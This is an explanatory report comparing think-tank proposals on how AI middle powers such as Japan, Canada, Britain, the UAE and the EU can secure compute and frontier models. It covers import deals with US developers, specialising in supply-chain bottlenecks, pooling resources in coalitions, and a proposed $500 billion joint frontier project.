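# What middle powers should do about AI: the think-tank debate

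## Which countries are middle powers in AI, and what choices they have

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a middle power is a country with real industrial and state capacity that does not itself build the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of these models, and the two countries hold most of the world's compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI. Japan, South Korea, Canada, Britain, India and the members of the European Union (EU) therefore rely on foreign suppliers for a technology that their governments want in hospitals, armies and factories. Policy institutes disagree about whether these countries should buy access from the United States, specialise in something others need, pool resources with one another, or deal with both the United States and China.

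The political impetus came from Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who urged middle powers to act together in a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He had already described an era of "variable geometry" in *The Economist*. *The Middle Power Moment* (Stewart Patrick, 2026) links that phrase to coalitions whose membership changes with the issue.

### Who counts

Patrick, who writes for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, finds no agreed definition or list of middle powers. The idea goes back to Giovanni Botero, a sixteenth-century Italian diplomat. Australian and Canadian diplomats revived it after 1945. Today the term could cover most of the G20 apart from the United States and China, though India, for one, regards itself as a future great power.

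Writers on AI have narrowed the term "middle power" in two ways, one based on ambition and the other on capacity. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London institute Chatham House, defines middle powers as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China but still aim to influence how AI is developed, used and governed, at home and abroad. The summary of Leicht and Ball's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) describes them as nations "with significant institutional and industrial capacity but without frontier AI development capability".

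The two tests disagree about borderline countries. Chatham House discusses Indonesia as a middle power even though gaps in skills and literacy hold back its use of AI. Leicht and Ball would first ask whether its economy and bureaucracy work well enough to give AI something to transform. A rich country content to buy whatever AI is on sale would pass their test but fail Chatham House's. Most of the important cases pass both, including those named in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, from the newsletter AI Frontiers, which lists Japan, India, Canada and much of Europe.

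### The AI stack

Every AI product depends on a series of inputs called the AI stack. Mines and power stations supply chip factories and data centres. Developers use the chips to train models on large datasets, and other firms turn the models into applications. Skilled people and legal rules matter at every layer. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a report from Brookings in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels, stress that a shortage in one layer affects the rest. Chips are the clearest example. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

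| Layer | What it supplies | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals | Raw materials for hardware | Australia mines lithium | Tanner and colleagues |
| Energy | Power for data centres | Canada has clean, fairly cheap electricity and a cool climate | Chatham House |
| Chips | Processors and memory | Taiwan makes almost all leading AI processors | Stanford HAI |
| Networks | Cables and telecoms equipment | Sweden ranks among the leading suppliers | Tanner and colleagues |
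| Data centres and cloud | Computing for rent | The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans a multi-gigawatt campus with US firms | Tanner and colleagues |
| Data | Material for training | India has scale | Tanner and colleagues |
| Models | Trained systems | France has Mistral, a leading developer | Chatham House |
| Applications | Tools for particular jobs | Germany can put AI to work in its factories | Tanner and colleagues |
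| Talent | Researchers and engineers | Britain has more than 85,000 AI professionals | Tanner and colleagues |
| Governance | Rules and testing | Singapore runs AI Verify, a testing framework | Tanner and colleagues |

The institutes disagree about which layer offers a middle power the most. Tanner and colleagues pick applications, because a few very rich firms dominate chips and frontier models, while almost any country can adapt software to its own language, laws and industries. Chatham House thinks energy may offer the most leverage, since electricity could become the main limit on AI by 2030, even for the United States. These answers are compatible, because a country can earn and save money with applications and use spare electricity to bargain.

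### Who holds the compute

Compute is the easiest layer to count. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that in May 2025 the United States contained about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15%. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI work. Germany, Japan and France, which once led in traditional supercomputing, had only marginal shares. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG that draws on Epoch and Federal Reserve data, puts the EU below 5%. The Chinese figure is the least certain. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch's data on China as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems.

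Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which traces chips through customs records, reported in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Its method differs from that of Epoch's 2025 count, so the lower Chinese figure does not prove that China's share fell. In both counts, less than a fifth of the total is left for all other countries, including the middle powers.

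Counting compute by location can also overstate how much a country controls. A data centre outside Paris may count towards France's total while a company in Seattle decides who gets to use it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. China's share also shrinks when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, which may be numerous.

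These figures are hard to reconcile with the Brookings report, in which Tanner and colleagues place the EU beside the United States and China as a broad leader, ahead in every layer except chip hardware. But they credit the EU with the strengths of its individual member states, and their data on data centres date from May 2021, before the current building boom. On compute for AI, the EU looks much more like Japan or Britain than like China.

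### Why no middle power can do it all

The main papers share the premise that no middle power can supply itself across the whole AI stack. Chatham House says that even the two superpowers cannot. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls self-sufficiency "a logistical impossibility for most countries".

Money is part of the reason. American private investment in AI was $109.1 billion in 2024, compared with $4.5 billion in Britain, and Chatham House estimates that the EU's €20 billion computing programme is about 5% of the $500 billion planned for Stargate, a single American data-centre project. But money would not be enough. Tanner and colleagues point out that one firm or country dominates some steps in the supply chain, including advanced lithography (the printing of circuits onto silicon), leading-edge chip fabrication and the refining of minerals. A government that built its own data centres would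 still need chips from Taiwan, whose factories need machines from the Netherlands.

Tanner and colleagues recommend what they call managed interdependence. A government first maps its dependencies layer by layer and picks the ones it can realistically address. It then spreads its purchases over several suppliers and partners, and writes technical standards and procurement rules that let it move data and software between suppliers. For cloud services, this means using more than one provider and putting safeguards into the contracts. They concede that these safeguards have limits under geopolitical stress, when a government would need them most. They also warn against overcorrecting by paying for domestic systems that cost more than foreign ones, perform worse, and end up unused.

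Some of the foreign suppliers fund the institutes giving this advice. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC donate to Brookings, and the first four or their subsidiaries also donate to CEPS. The Brookings report discloses this and denies that the donations influenced its findings. The other institutes reach the same premise, so it does not depend on the Brookings report.

Hardly anyone proposes complete self-sufficiency. The backers of EuroStack, a European campaign for home-grown digital infrastructure, want about €300 billion over ten years, but even they have in mind shared infrastructure rather than a complete stack. The institutes disagree about how much a country should own, and at which layers of the stack, so they use the phrase "sovereign AI" very differently. They all mean AI that a state can direct or keep running by itself, but some would require domestic ownership and others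 would accept a good contract.

### Chatham House's four paths

Chatham House sorts the choices into four paths: specialise, align, share and hedge.

A country that specialises tries to make itself indispensable at one point in the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and this gives the Netherlands something to bargain with. Guessing which niche will matter in the 2030s is difficult, and so is keeping hold of it. Britain produced DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, and let Google buy it in 2014 for around $500 million, which Chatham House counts as a major strategic loss.

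A middle power that aligns commits to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, as the UAE has done with the United States. This is the quickest way to get the best systems, but the country loses access to the rival bloc's technology and has few options if the superpower's priorities change. Chatham House calls alignment a bet that one superpower will stay both willing and able to supply the technology.

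Countries can share by pooling their money, rules and purchasing power. The EU has gone furthest, with joint supercomputers and a common AI law. But its members still depend overwhelmingly on American companies for cloud services and frontier models, and Chatham House does not expect the bloc to become a frontier leader. Smaller groups, such as the Nordic countries, might coordinate more easily.

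Hedging means keeping several suppliers or partners, including rival ones, so that no single one can dictate terms. Open-weight models help because their developers publish the trained parameters, and anyone with enough hardware can run them. But a government that hedges needs experts who can make the different systems work together, and it may arouse suspicion in Washington, Beijing and Brussels.

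Chatham House gives Japan and Singapore as its examples of hedging. Japan fits only loosely, because it is protecting itself against losing American supply rather than playing the United States and China off against each other. It combines Nvidia chips and American cloud services with domestic telecoms firms and Japanese-language models, and Chatham House mentions no Chinese supplier in its account of Japan.

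### Control, Steer, Depend

A single label per country hides this kind of mixture. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) avoids this by classifying each layer of the stack separately as Control, Steer or Depend. A government has Control when it owns a system, holds legal authority over it or has exclusive command of its operation. It Steers when it shapes the outcome through regulation, procurement, partnerships or standards, and it Depends when it relies on a foreign provider. The institute insists that these categories are not a ranking. Control is expensive and can leave a country with a worse version of something it could have bought, while dependence can be sensible where no domestic provider could do the job.

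In compute, the institute cites Japan's FugakuNEXT supercomputer as a case of Control. The government also supports Japanese open-weight models, mainly so that essential services could keep running on domestic systems if access to foreign ones failed. In governance, Japan steers, chiefly through the Hiroshima AI Process, in which it led the G7 countries towards common principles for advanced AI. It depends on others for frontier models and much of its energy. Even FugakuNEXT is only partly a case of Control, because Japan's research institute Riken is developing it with Nvidia as well as Fujitsu, so Japan will control how the machine runs but not the supply of all its components.

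The UAE puts moving quickly on AI ahead of protecting itself against dependence on foreign suppliers. The Tony Blair Institute classes its approach to AI in national security, government data and public services as Control, backed by state money and plentiful energy. The country has its own open-weight models, Falcon and Jais, but depends on foreign suppliers for chips and frontier models. Under a partnership it negotiated with the United States, it gets advanced American compute and in return accepts export controls and limits on work with China.

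How much control the Emiratis have is open to dispute. Tanner and colleagues examined the 2024 agreement between Microsoft and G42, the UAE's state-aligned AI group. G42 owns the physical infrastructure, but Microsoft runs the operations and cloud services and makes many of the security and compliance decisions. The Control category treats ownership and command as alternatives, but in this agreement they are held by different parties.

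The UAE's bargain with Washington illustrates a further distinction, between negotiated and passive dependence, which the Tony Blair Institute calls "maker" and "taker" dependence. A maker gets something lasting from the relationship, such as joint development or technology transfer. India's semiconductor programme, for example, ties foreign partnerships to production at home. A taker adopts a foreign system whole and has little or no ability to modify, audit or govern it, so a long contract can lock its public services into one supplier.

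The institute advises governments to stay out of the second position by seeking multi-year agreements with reserved compute, stable prices, audit rights and a promise not to interrupt service. This advice is useful for dealing with a company but weaker against a foreign government, because a supplier under an export ban cannot keep that promise. Negotiation still improves the terms of dependence and builds skills for later.

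### Whom the institutes advise

How heavily an author weighs that risk depends partly on the intended reader. An adviser to Washington can treat reliable American supply as a policy the United States may adopt, but an adviser to Ottawa or Tokyo has to plan for the possibility that supply will be unreliable. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and much of Carnegie's work advise Washington on what to offer other countries. The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), Chatham House and the Tony Blair Institute address the governments that have to choose. Brookings addresses both, since the forum behind its report brings together officials from the United States, the EU and five other governments.

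Although Leicht is a fellow at Carnegie and Ball has advised the White House on AI, they write about the problem facing countries that buy AI. They tell middle powers to stop competing to build frontier models and instead compete at using them. That plan works only if those countries keep getting access to the models, and the first open question Leicht and Ball list is which contracts, technical arrangements and institutions could guarantee that access.

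## Relying on the United States for compute and models

Under the adoption strategy that Leicht and Ball recommend, a middle power would buy frontier models, mostly from American companies, and fit them into ministries, hospitals and firms. They expect this work to take a generation, and they do not settle how to do the hardest parts. A government would have to reorganise a civil service that developed without AI. It would also have to support its citizens while AI shifts income from wages to capital, and from the importing country to the countries that build the models.

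### The case for importing

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that a merely good model will often not be enough. Firms with weaker AI may lose business to foreign rivals with stronger systems, as already happens in high-frequency trading, where firms invest heavily to gain microseconds. Governments will receive large numbers of AI-written filings and legal challenges, and will need comparable tools to process them. Criminals and hostile states will get near-frontier AI by stealing models, bypassing their safeguards or downloading open-weight ones.

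Leicht concedes that all of this is uncertain. The security argument is the most persuasive, because defenders have to match what attackers can do. The economic argument relies on an industry that is unusually sensitive to small advantages, and a hospital or a carmaker may gain little from the most recent few months of AI progress.

Leicht sees no realistic way for middle powers to build such models themselves. Even their most ambitious projects would only match the capacity the United States had a year earlier. National champions such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere survive by copying the leaders' methods at lower cost. If copying keeps costing a fixed share of what the leaders spend, and the leaders take most of the revenue, the followers will lose more money each year. He worries even more about the politics. A government that has put a few hundred million into a champion will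 be tempted to wait another year for results, and to make its own offices use the champion's products in the meantime.

He argues that open-weight models are usually a generation behind and that their developers may stop publishing them. With ordinary subscriptions, the supplier can change the price, the terms and the choice of models. He therefore wants governments to negotiate access for the whole country.

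### How a compute-for-access deal works

In a compute-for-access deal, the host country provides a site and power for a data centre, which an American developer or cloud company builds. The government also signs a long-term framework agreement with the developer. The agreement specifies which AI capabilities the government will receive, and sets guarantees and conditions for the developer's contracts with the country's private firms. Those firms still buy access through subscriptions or software connections, but on terms their government has helped to set. The country can also contract for models run in data centres abroad, so that it does not depend on one site.

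OpenAI already offers a version of this through its Stargate projects with individual countries, though Leicht considers most of them too small to supply a national economy. He thinks the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States came closest to what he has in mind, but it has stalled.

Leicht distinguishes three risks for the importer, because protection against one may be useless against another.

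A US developer could behave like an aggressive software company, charging more each year or withholding its full-strength model. The remedy is competition between developers. A government should avoid data-centre deals that tie it to one developer's models, and should own the software that connects models to its public services so that it can switch models.

**Restricted supply.** An exporter might hold back computing power to raise prices, or divert it to training and to customers at home. Contracts offer limited protection, since the exporter can always claim a technical shortage, and importers can't stockpile AI as they can oil. Leicht recommends buying from data centres in many places, such as Norway, the Gulf and the importing country itself. This would protect well against a local electricity shortage, but less well against a decision in Washington if every site ran American models.

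Leicht calls a complete cut-off a nuclear option for the exporter, because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. The importer cannot remove the risk without building its own models on its own compute, which he thinks would bankrupt it in peacetime. It can limit the damage by running its most sensitive security applications in high-security data centres, under contracts written for the purpose. It can also keep a weaker developer available as a fallback. European allies might share Mistral as their fallback, which would help to keep the company alive. But they would have to pay for it every year without letting it distort their purchases, and Leicht doubts that governments can do that.

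### What a data centre is worth

How much access a country can obtain depends partly on how much companies want to build there. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), models the finances of the same 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, Britain and the United States. The total for each country combines construction, chips, electricity, taxes and revenue over twelve years with the business's estimated value afterwards. In the United States, the total was about $10 billion.

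They then changed one condition at a time. These are the losses for the American site:

| Change | Loss in lifetime value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | about $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives disappear | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | about $178 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |
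| Federal upfront tax deduction for equipment disappears | $61 million |

Electricity costs matter less than governments tend to assume, because they come to under 5% of a data centre's revenue in one model's baseline. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the capital cost of current data centres, and their prices are much the same everywhere.

The cost of delay comes largely from the discount rate, the percentage by which investors mark down money that arrives later. Phillips-Robins and colleagues use about 6% a year after inflation. At that rate, delaying $10 billion of value by one year reduces it by about $566 million, close to their result. The figure leaves out what a developer might lose by falling behind its competitors, so a company racing to train the next model could value a lost year much more highly.

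Data centres take much longer to build in some countries than in others. The authors estimate that getting from project approval to the first running chips takes 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Their estimates for most of the other countries are between two and three years. The main obstacle is usually the wait for a grid connection, which some American developers avoid by installing gas turbines on site.

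The UAE ranks first for lifetime value, about 3.5% ahead of the United States, followed by Finland, Canada and India. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, and India would rise to second if it built a year faster. Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, during its war with the United States. The rankings exclude the war's effects, which the authors modelled separately. A six-month delay, with more expensive construction and insurance, would put the UAE slightly behind the United States. A one-year delay, with even higher costs, would put it sixth.

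Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative and trust the trends more than any single number. Much of the relevant data is private, and their estimates of build times are judgements based on a limited set of projects. The estimates also leave out the time spent finding land and getting planning permission, so they could miss some of the worst delays.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that a data centre earns the same revenue in every country. In the model, 5% more revenue raises a data centre's lifetime value by about 8.5%, which more than offsets a year's delay. The authors checked cloud prices and found that most countries were within 10% of one another, but South Korea's prices were 23% higher. South Korea may therefore be a much better site than its 40-month build time suggests.

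The authors' practical advice still holds despite these doubts. They tell governments to speed up permits and grid connections rather than offer financial incentives. India has instead offered foreign operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which could cost it more than half a billion dollars for one eligible 100-megawatt site. Faster approval would be cheaper, and a government could reserve it for companies that accept its terms on access.

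### What the host controls

A government can tax the operator of a data centre on its territory, inspect the building, require certain data to stay in the country and insist on local partners. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare large hosts to the oil producers of OPEC, because a country or bloc with a single-digit percentage share of world compute could do harm by threatening to switch it off. But carrying out the threat would also interrupt the host's own services and deter future investors.

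None of these powers gives the host control of the models. The operator runs the chips, and the developer decides which models to make available on them. If a disagreement ended the relationship, the developer would stop sending new versions, and a copy already running in the country would soon be out of date.

The operator also remains subject to the law of its home country. Under the CLOUD Act, US authorities can compel a company to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, explains that customers who encrypt their data and hold the keys themselves can limit what the company can disclose. For the most sensitive work, he considers a domestically controlled operator the strongest protection.

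Whyman's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, criticises governments that demand full operational control of cloud services or majority local ownership. He argues that such rules raise costs and slow growth without making systems technically more secure, and that a country can have sovereign AI without a sovereign cloud. But a well-protected server can still belong to a company that has to obey an American order, so his point about technical security does not resolve the legal concern.

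### What Washington offers

American institutes mostly agree that the United States should export AI to its partners, but they propose limits. In the CNAS report *Global Compute and National Security* (July 2025), Egan proposes keeping the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies, and supplying other partners with compute below that level. She argues that access to useful applications would make these partners less interested in building their own frontier systems. She selects six priority countries.

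| Country | What the United States should pursue | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | More secure data centres, in the Gulf and elsewhere | Safeguards to stop either country overtaking the United States in compute |
| India | A jointly designed AI agreement, with work on public services and medicines | A counterweight to Chinese influence in the region |
| Brazil | Chip exports, plus cooperation in fields such as agriculture | Controls to stop China using the compute remotely |
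| Australia | Joint frontier data centres on remote, guarded sites | Ample land and energy, and a long record of hosting a secret joint base |
| Britain | Joint frontier projects | Skilled researchers and expertise in testing models |

The Gulf deals were already under way. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and for the UAE to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Egan gives Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands a different role, as partners in enforcing controls on chip technology. Under her plan, several of the richest middle powers would therefore take on more in obligations than they would receive in compute.

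The US government's main tool for wider sales is the American AI Exports Program. The Commerce Department is organising it around groups of companies that sell chips, cloud services, models and applications as a package, with diplomatic support and possibly public loans. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, telling governments in February 2026 that they could have sovereign AI "within your borders, under your control".

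Chavez, a CNAS fellow who once worked on policy at Google, finds the offer much narrower than that. Buyers could configure the systems and set rules for their use, but the United States would keep control of the underlying chips and frontier models. The administration has not promised uninterrupted access or a right to keep systems running if American policy changes. It also has not made clear whether a buyer could add Chinese models to the package.

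In CSIS's *An “America First” Tech Stack Cannot Be America Alone*, the retired ambassador Steve Lang urges the administration to include allied companies such as Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung in the programme, and to extend it to networks as well as AI. He also wants much more generous export finance, because existing American loans have made little difference against subsidised Chinese equipment. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, which followed a research trip in late 2024, treats the UAE as a test of how Washington should deal with countries that want good relations with both the United States and China.

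Pax Silica is a US-led declaration of December 2025 in which partner countries pledge to coordinate on investment security, infrastructure and enforcement across the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to frontier models. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, counts 24 participating governments. The declaration does not name China, but Byrappa, Buzna and Kovats (2026) interpret it as a response to Chinese dominance, above all in rare earths. China mined 69.2% of the world's output of these metals in 2024.

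Pax Silica could be better for a middle power than the export programme, because it recruits partners as producers rather than customers. Chavez argues that a country which makes part of the supply chain gains some leverage over the rest. But the declaration is still mostly a statement of intent. Cytera's *Pax Silica* criticises it for lacking clear membership rules, defined duties and specific projects. Leicht's *Forging a Pax Silica* supports the goal but doubts that the United States still has the reputation to hold such an order together.

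### The cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, a leading American developer, to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic suspended both models for all users, and access returned only after the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

The order covered only two models from one company and lasted eighteen days. Leicht's remedy for rising prices, the ability to switch models, would have helped most, because a ministry could have moved its work to another developer. A local data centre would have helped little, because the order applied to people by nationality and would have covered a German official using a server in Frankfurt.

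Kerry thinks the political damage will outlast the interruption. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology sovereignty, called the episode "another wake-up call" for Europe. Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of American surveillance. He remembers that foreign customers quickly began looking for alternatives. President Obama's assurance that one programme did not apply to US citizens made matters worse abroad. Kerry argues that the June order repeated the mistake by treating allies as adversaries.

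Chavez had similarly argued four months earlier that tariff disputes and doubts about American commitments push governments to reduce their dependence on American AI, even when the product is good. He recommends clear rules on when Washington may suspend service, and a practical right for customers to move elsewhere. CNAS (2026) also urges the export programme to offer technical protections for data, because verbal assurances will not satisfy foreign governments.

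The growing number of national AI projects fits this account but does not prove it. CNAS's Sovereign AI Index (2026) lists 67 countries and the EU as backing such projects by mid-2026, up from 16 governments in 2023. The busiest six months were the second half of 2025, well before the order to Anthropic. Governments also start these projects to support local languages and industries. Most countries in the index are far from replacing American suppliers, and 40% have only one project.

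American suppliers' own interests may give importers some protection. A cut-off costs these companies money, so they have a reason to lobby against it, and large foreign contracts would give them a stronger one. The June episode is weak evidence for this. Anthropic's American customers also lost access, so the quick reversal does not show how hard a company would fight for foreign customers alone.

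The companies can also withhold models on their own initiative. If a developer paused general release of its new models while it improved its filters against misuse, a contract for its latest public model would remain valid but provide nothing new. A government that wanted more would have to negotiate pre-release access. Foreign diplomats had already complained to Kerry about Project Glasswing, which reviewed Anthropic's Mythos model before its release and at first admitted only American participants.

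## Specialising and pooling resources with other middle powers

A government that wants early access to a model has a stronger case if it controls something American companies need and cannot soon replace. Writers on AI call this a bottleneck, meaning a step in the AI supply chain, or in the use of AI, that few suppliers can perform. A country can specialise in a bottleneck on its own, or pool its bottlenecks, money and purchasing with other countries. The Netherlands' experience suggests that specialising without partners may not be enough.

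### How a bottleneck gives leverage

The best-known bottlenecks are in chipmaking. The Dutch company ASML controls 79% of the world market for lithography, according to ECFR's *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy*. South Korea leads in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to AI processors. Nvidia's products depend on both.

ECFR proposes that the EU use this dependence as leverage. Europe would keep exporting lithography machines and ask in return for compute, or for access to the best foreign models rather than downgraded versions. A threat to stop exports works only if the buyer can't get a substitute and has no stronger threat of its own, and if the seller can bear the lost sales.

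ASML's customers have no substitute for its machines, but the Netherlands would bear most of the cost of an export ban, and ECFR expects this to divide the EU. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj (probably Guy Ward-Jackson, a contributor to the Tony Blair Institute's paper on sovereignty) argues that ASML gave the Dutch almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls, because Washington could retaliate through security, finance and trade. Instead, the company attracted more American pressure. American export rules also cover some foreign equipment made with American technology, so the Dutch government does not fully control ASML's exports.

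Leicht sees more promise downstream, where firms turn AI's output into products. An AI system may design a drug, but someone still has to test it on patients and manufacture it. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he describes a robot factory connected to an American model. The model proposes a change to a component, the factory makes it, and sensors record how well it works. The model then uses the results to propose another change. Leicht thinks such a factory could be almost as hard to build as the model itself. If this forecast is right, Germany, Japan and South Korea would have something to offer besides chip equipment.

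### How a country loses one

Leicht wants governments to screen takeovers of industrial companies. He worries that owners who underestimate AI will accept a few billion dollars for a company they thought was worth a few hundred million, when it could later have secured their country's place in the AI economy. He cites Jeff Bezos's company Prometheus as a buyer that could acquire industrial firms now and reorganise them around stronger AI later.

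Screening would not help a factory that American companies do not need. If a plant lacks sensors, adaptable workers or legal permission to share its data, an AI developer may find it cheaper to build a new one in the United States. Leicht therefore tells governments to help manufacturers modernise before they seek partnerships.

Caffarra (2026) argues in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* that betting European industry on integration with American AI companies is a recipe for further capture. The weak point in Leicht's plan is the factory's data, which makes the factory attractive to a developer, but which the developer could also use to learn how to replace it. Federated training offers some protection, because it allows a shared model to be trained on data from several factories without the raw data leaving them.

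### Many small projects

Most governments have so far funded their AI projects separately. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects, and ten countries account for nearly 40% of them. Four-fifths of those launched in the first half of 2026 were for infrastructure, such as data centres. Only a handful of places, including India, South Korea, Britain and Taiwan, have working programmes in compute, models and data at once.

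About 40% of the model projects now train a system from scratch. Roughly two-thirds of these systems have fewer than 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while the Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Small models can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted the Swiss model Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model outperformed Meta's Llama Scout at the task. But a translation tool gives Switzerland little to bargain with, and the number of projects does not measure how much any of them could do if American supply stopped.

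### Modular sovereignty

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (September 2026) proposes "modular sovereignty", in which countries would share whatever needs scale, including large training runs, compute, testing and carefully governed datasets. Companies and governments would then build their own applications on this common base. Europe, Japan and South Korea would form the core, and others could join later.

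The plan concentrates on physical AI, meaning AI that controls robots, vehicles and industrial equipment. American companies are less entrenched there than in office software, but Chinese companies are strong. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Brookings therefore advises focusing on hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and other regulated systems, whose operators may care more about who controls the software than what it costs, rather than competing on price.

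Brookings wants to start with Noetra, a Japanese venture that is developing models for robotics and physical AI. Forty-four companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, and its industrial participants include Sony, SoftBank and Honda. It plans a model for around fiscal year 2028 that handles several kinds of data, and one for around 2030 that is designed for robots.

Noetra's planned cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin GPUs, which leaves it exposed to American export controls. Brookings suggests that the coalition buy and stockpile chips together, support Japanese and Korean chipmakers, and keep open-weight models as a fallback. It accepts that none of this would close the gap in frontier compute. A stockpile would let Noetra keep working through a short embargo, but it would lose value as newer chips arrived.

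Members of the coalition that supplied money, energy, data or purchase commitments would receive matching rights to shared infrastructure and intellectual property. Major decisions would need a supermajority, so that no single member could block them. Members could still work with American or Chinese companies, but could not divert shared assets to them.

Brookings draws its organisational lesson from comparing Airbus with Gaia-X, a European data and cloud infrastructure project. Airbus had a company with its own balance sheet, clear responsibility for delivering aircraft, and launch customers who placed binding orders. Gaia-X had a standards association, little capital and no product that a single party was responsible for, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. The comparison supports binding orders. But a frontier model can fall behind within months, while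 an aircraft stays on the market for decades, so an AI version of Airbus would need its customers to order again much sooner.

### What governments could buy

The EU's plan to build AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres, shows how little public investment is available. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven gigafactories, with up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and a hoped-for €20 billion or more from private investors. By comparison, five American technology companies may together spend over $700 billion in 2026. The first gigafactories will probably not open until about mid-2028.

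EU public authorities buy roughly €2 trillion of goods, services and works each year. If they committed 1% of that to suppliers in the coalition, they would spend €20 billion a year, twice the public money in the gigafactory tender. Suppliers could borrow against the signed contracts, and governments would not need the unanimous agreement that a new EU budget resource requires.

Only part of the €20 billion would go to model development or compute, because the contracts would have to pay for working hospital or railway systems. Brookings thinks a credible effort needs several hundred billion dollars over several years. It also proposes a common European bond, but admits that member states have not agreed on one.

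Brookings and Leicht disagree most directly about procurement. Brookings wants governments to commit a fixed share of purchases in certain categories and let Japanese, Korean and European suppliers compete in one another's tenders. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) warns that making firms buy from a weaker domestic supplier forces a "sub-par economic input" on them. He would accept such protection only for a project that was genuinely competing at the frontier.

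The Brookings proposal would reduce the danger by limiting the purchase commitment to systems where control matters and by letting suppliers adapt foreign open-weight models. The danger is still greatest in cyber defence, where a weaker product could leave a power grid exposed. Governments could meet Leicht's objection by setting performance standards in each contract and releasing buyers whose supplier fails to meet them. But Brookings wants contracts that suppliers can borrow against, and these terms would make that harder.

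### ECFR's "just enough"

Giorgos Verdi makes a more specifically European case in ECFR's *Get over your X*. The paper opens with a fictional American order in November 2026 that restricts digital services abroad. The real, far narrower order against Anthropic came five months before that date.

Verdi wants "just enough" European capability to withstand such a decision. European products would compete with American ones rather than replace them everywhere, and public administration and defence would switch first. Tourism and farming could keep using American services at lower risk. He prioritises space, chips, cloud computing and AI, where he thinks the EU is most vulnerable to political pressure.

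He proposes raising the EU's share of the world's compute to 5% within two to five years and 10% within five to ten. He expects the gigafactories and France's data-centre plans together to provide only about 2% by 2027. Like Brookings, he would use public purchasing, with quotas for European suppliers. He would also direct much of the EU's AI funding to open-source models.

Verdi expects the United States to object and suggests making concessions, as Europe did while developing Galileo, its satellite-navigation system. One example is helping the United States keep its advantage in AI compute. This is hard to reconcile with raising Europe's own share to 10%, because a larger share for Europe means a smaller share for others. Verdi also acknowledges that American companies could still own much of Europe's compute, since the target counts compute by location.

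### The $500 billion project

The Brookings and ECFR plans would leave middle powers without a frontier model. In *The Moonshot*, written in June 2026 just after the order against Anthropic, Leicht estimates that getting one would cost about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class Nvidia chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
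| Cheaper electricity and payments to win public support | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | $65 billion |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented compute and government supercomputers for the early work | $25 billion |
| Power generation, grid improvements and energy | $13 billion |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

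Leicht calls these informed guesses, and some are loose. He budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at his own rate of $5–8 million each per year, they would cost less than $5 billion. The chips matter much more. The project would need over a hundred times as many as Noetra plans to use, though Noetra's are a newer type.

He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and invite Britain, Japan and South Korea to join later. Members would commit most of their money at the start and could not withdraw it. A company organised like an American AI developer would run the work, while senior officials from each country handled relations with governments.

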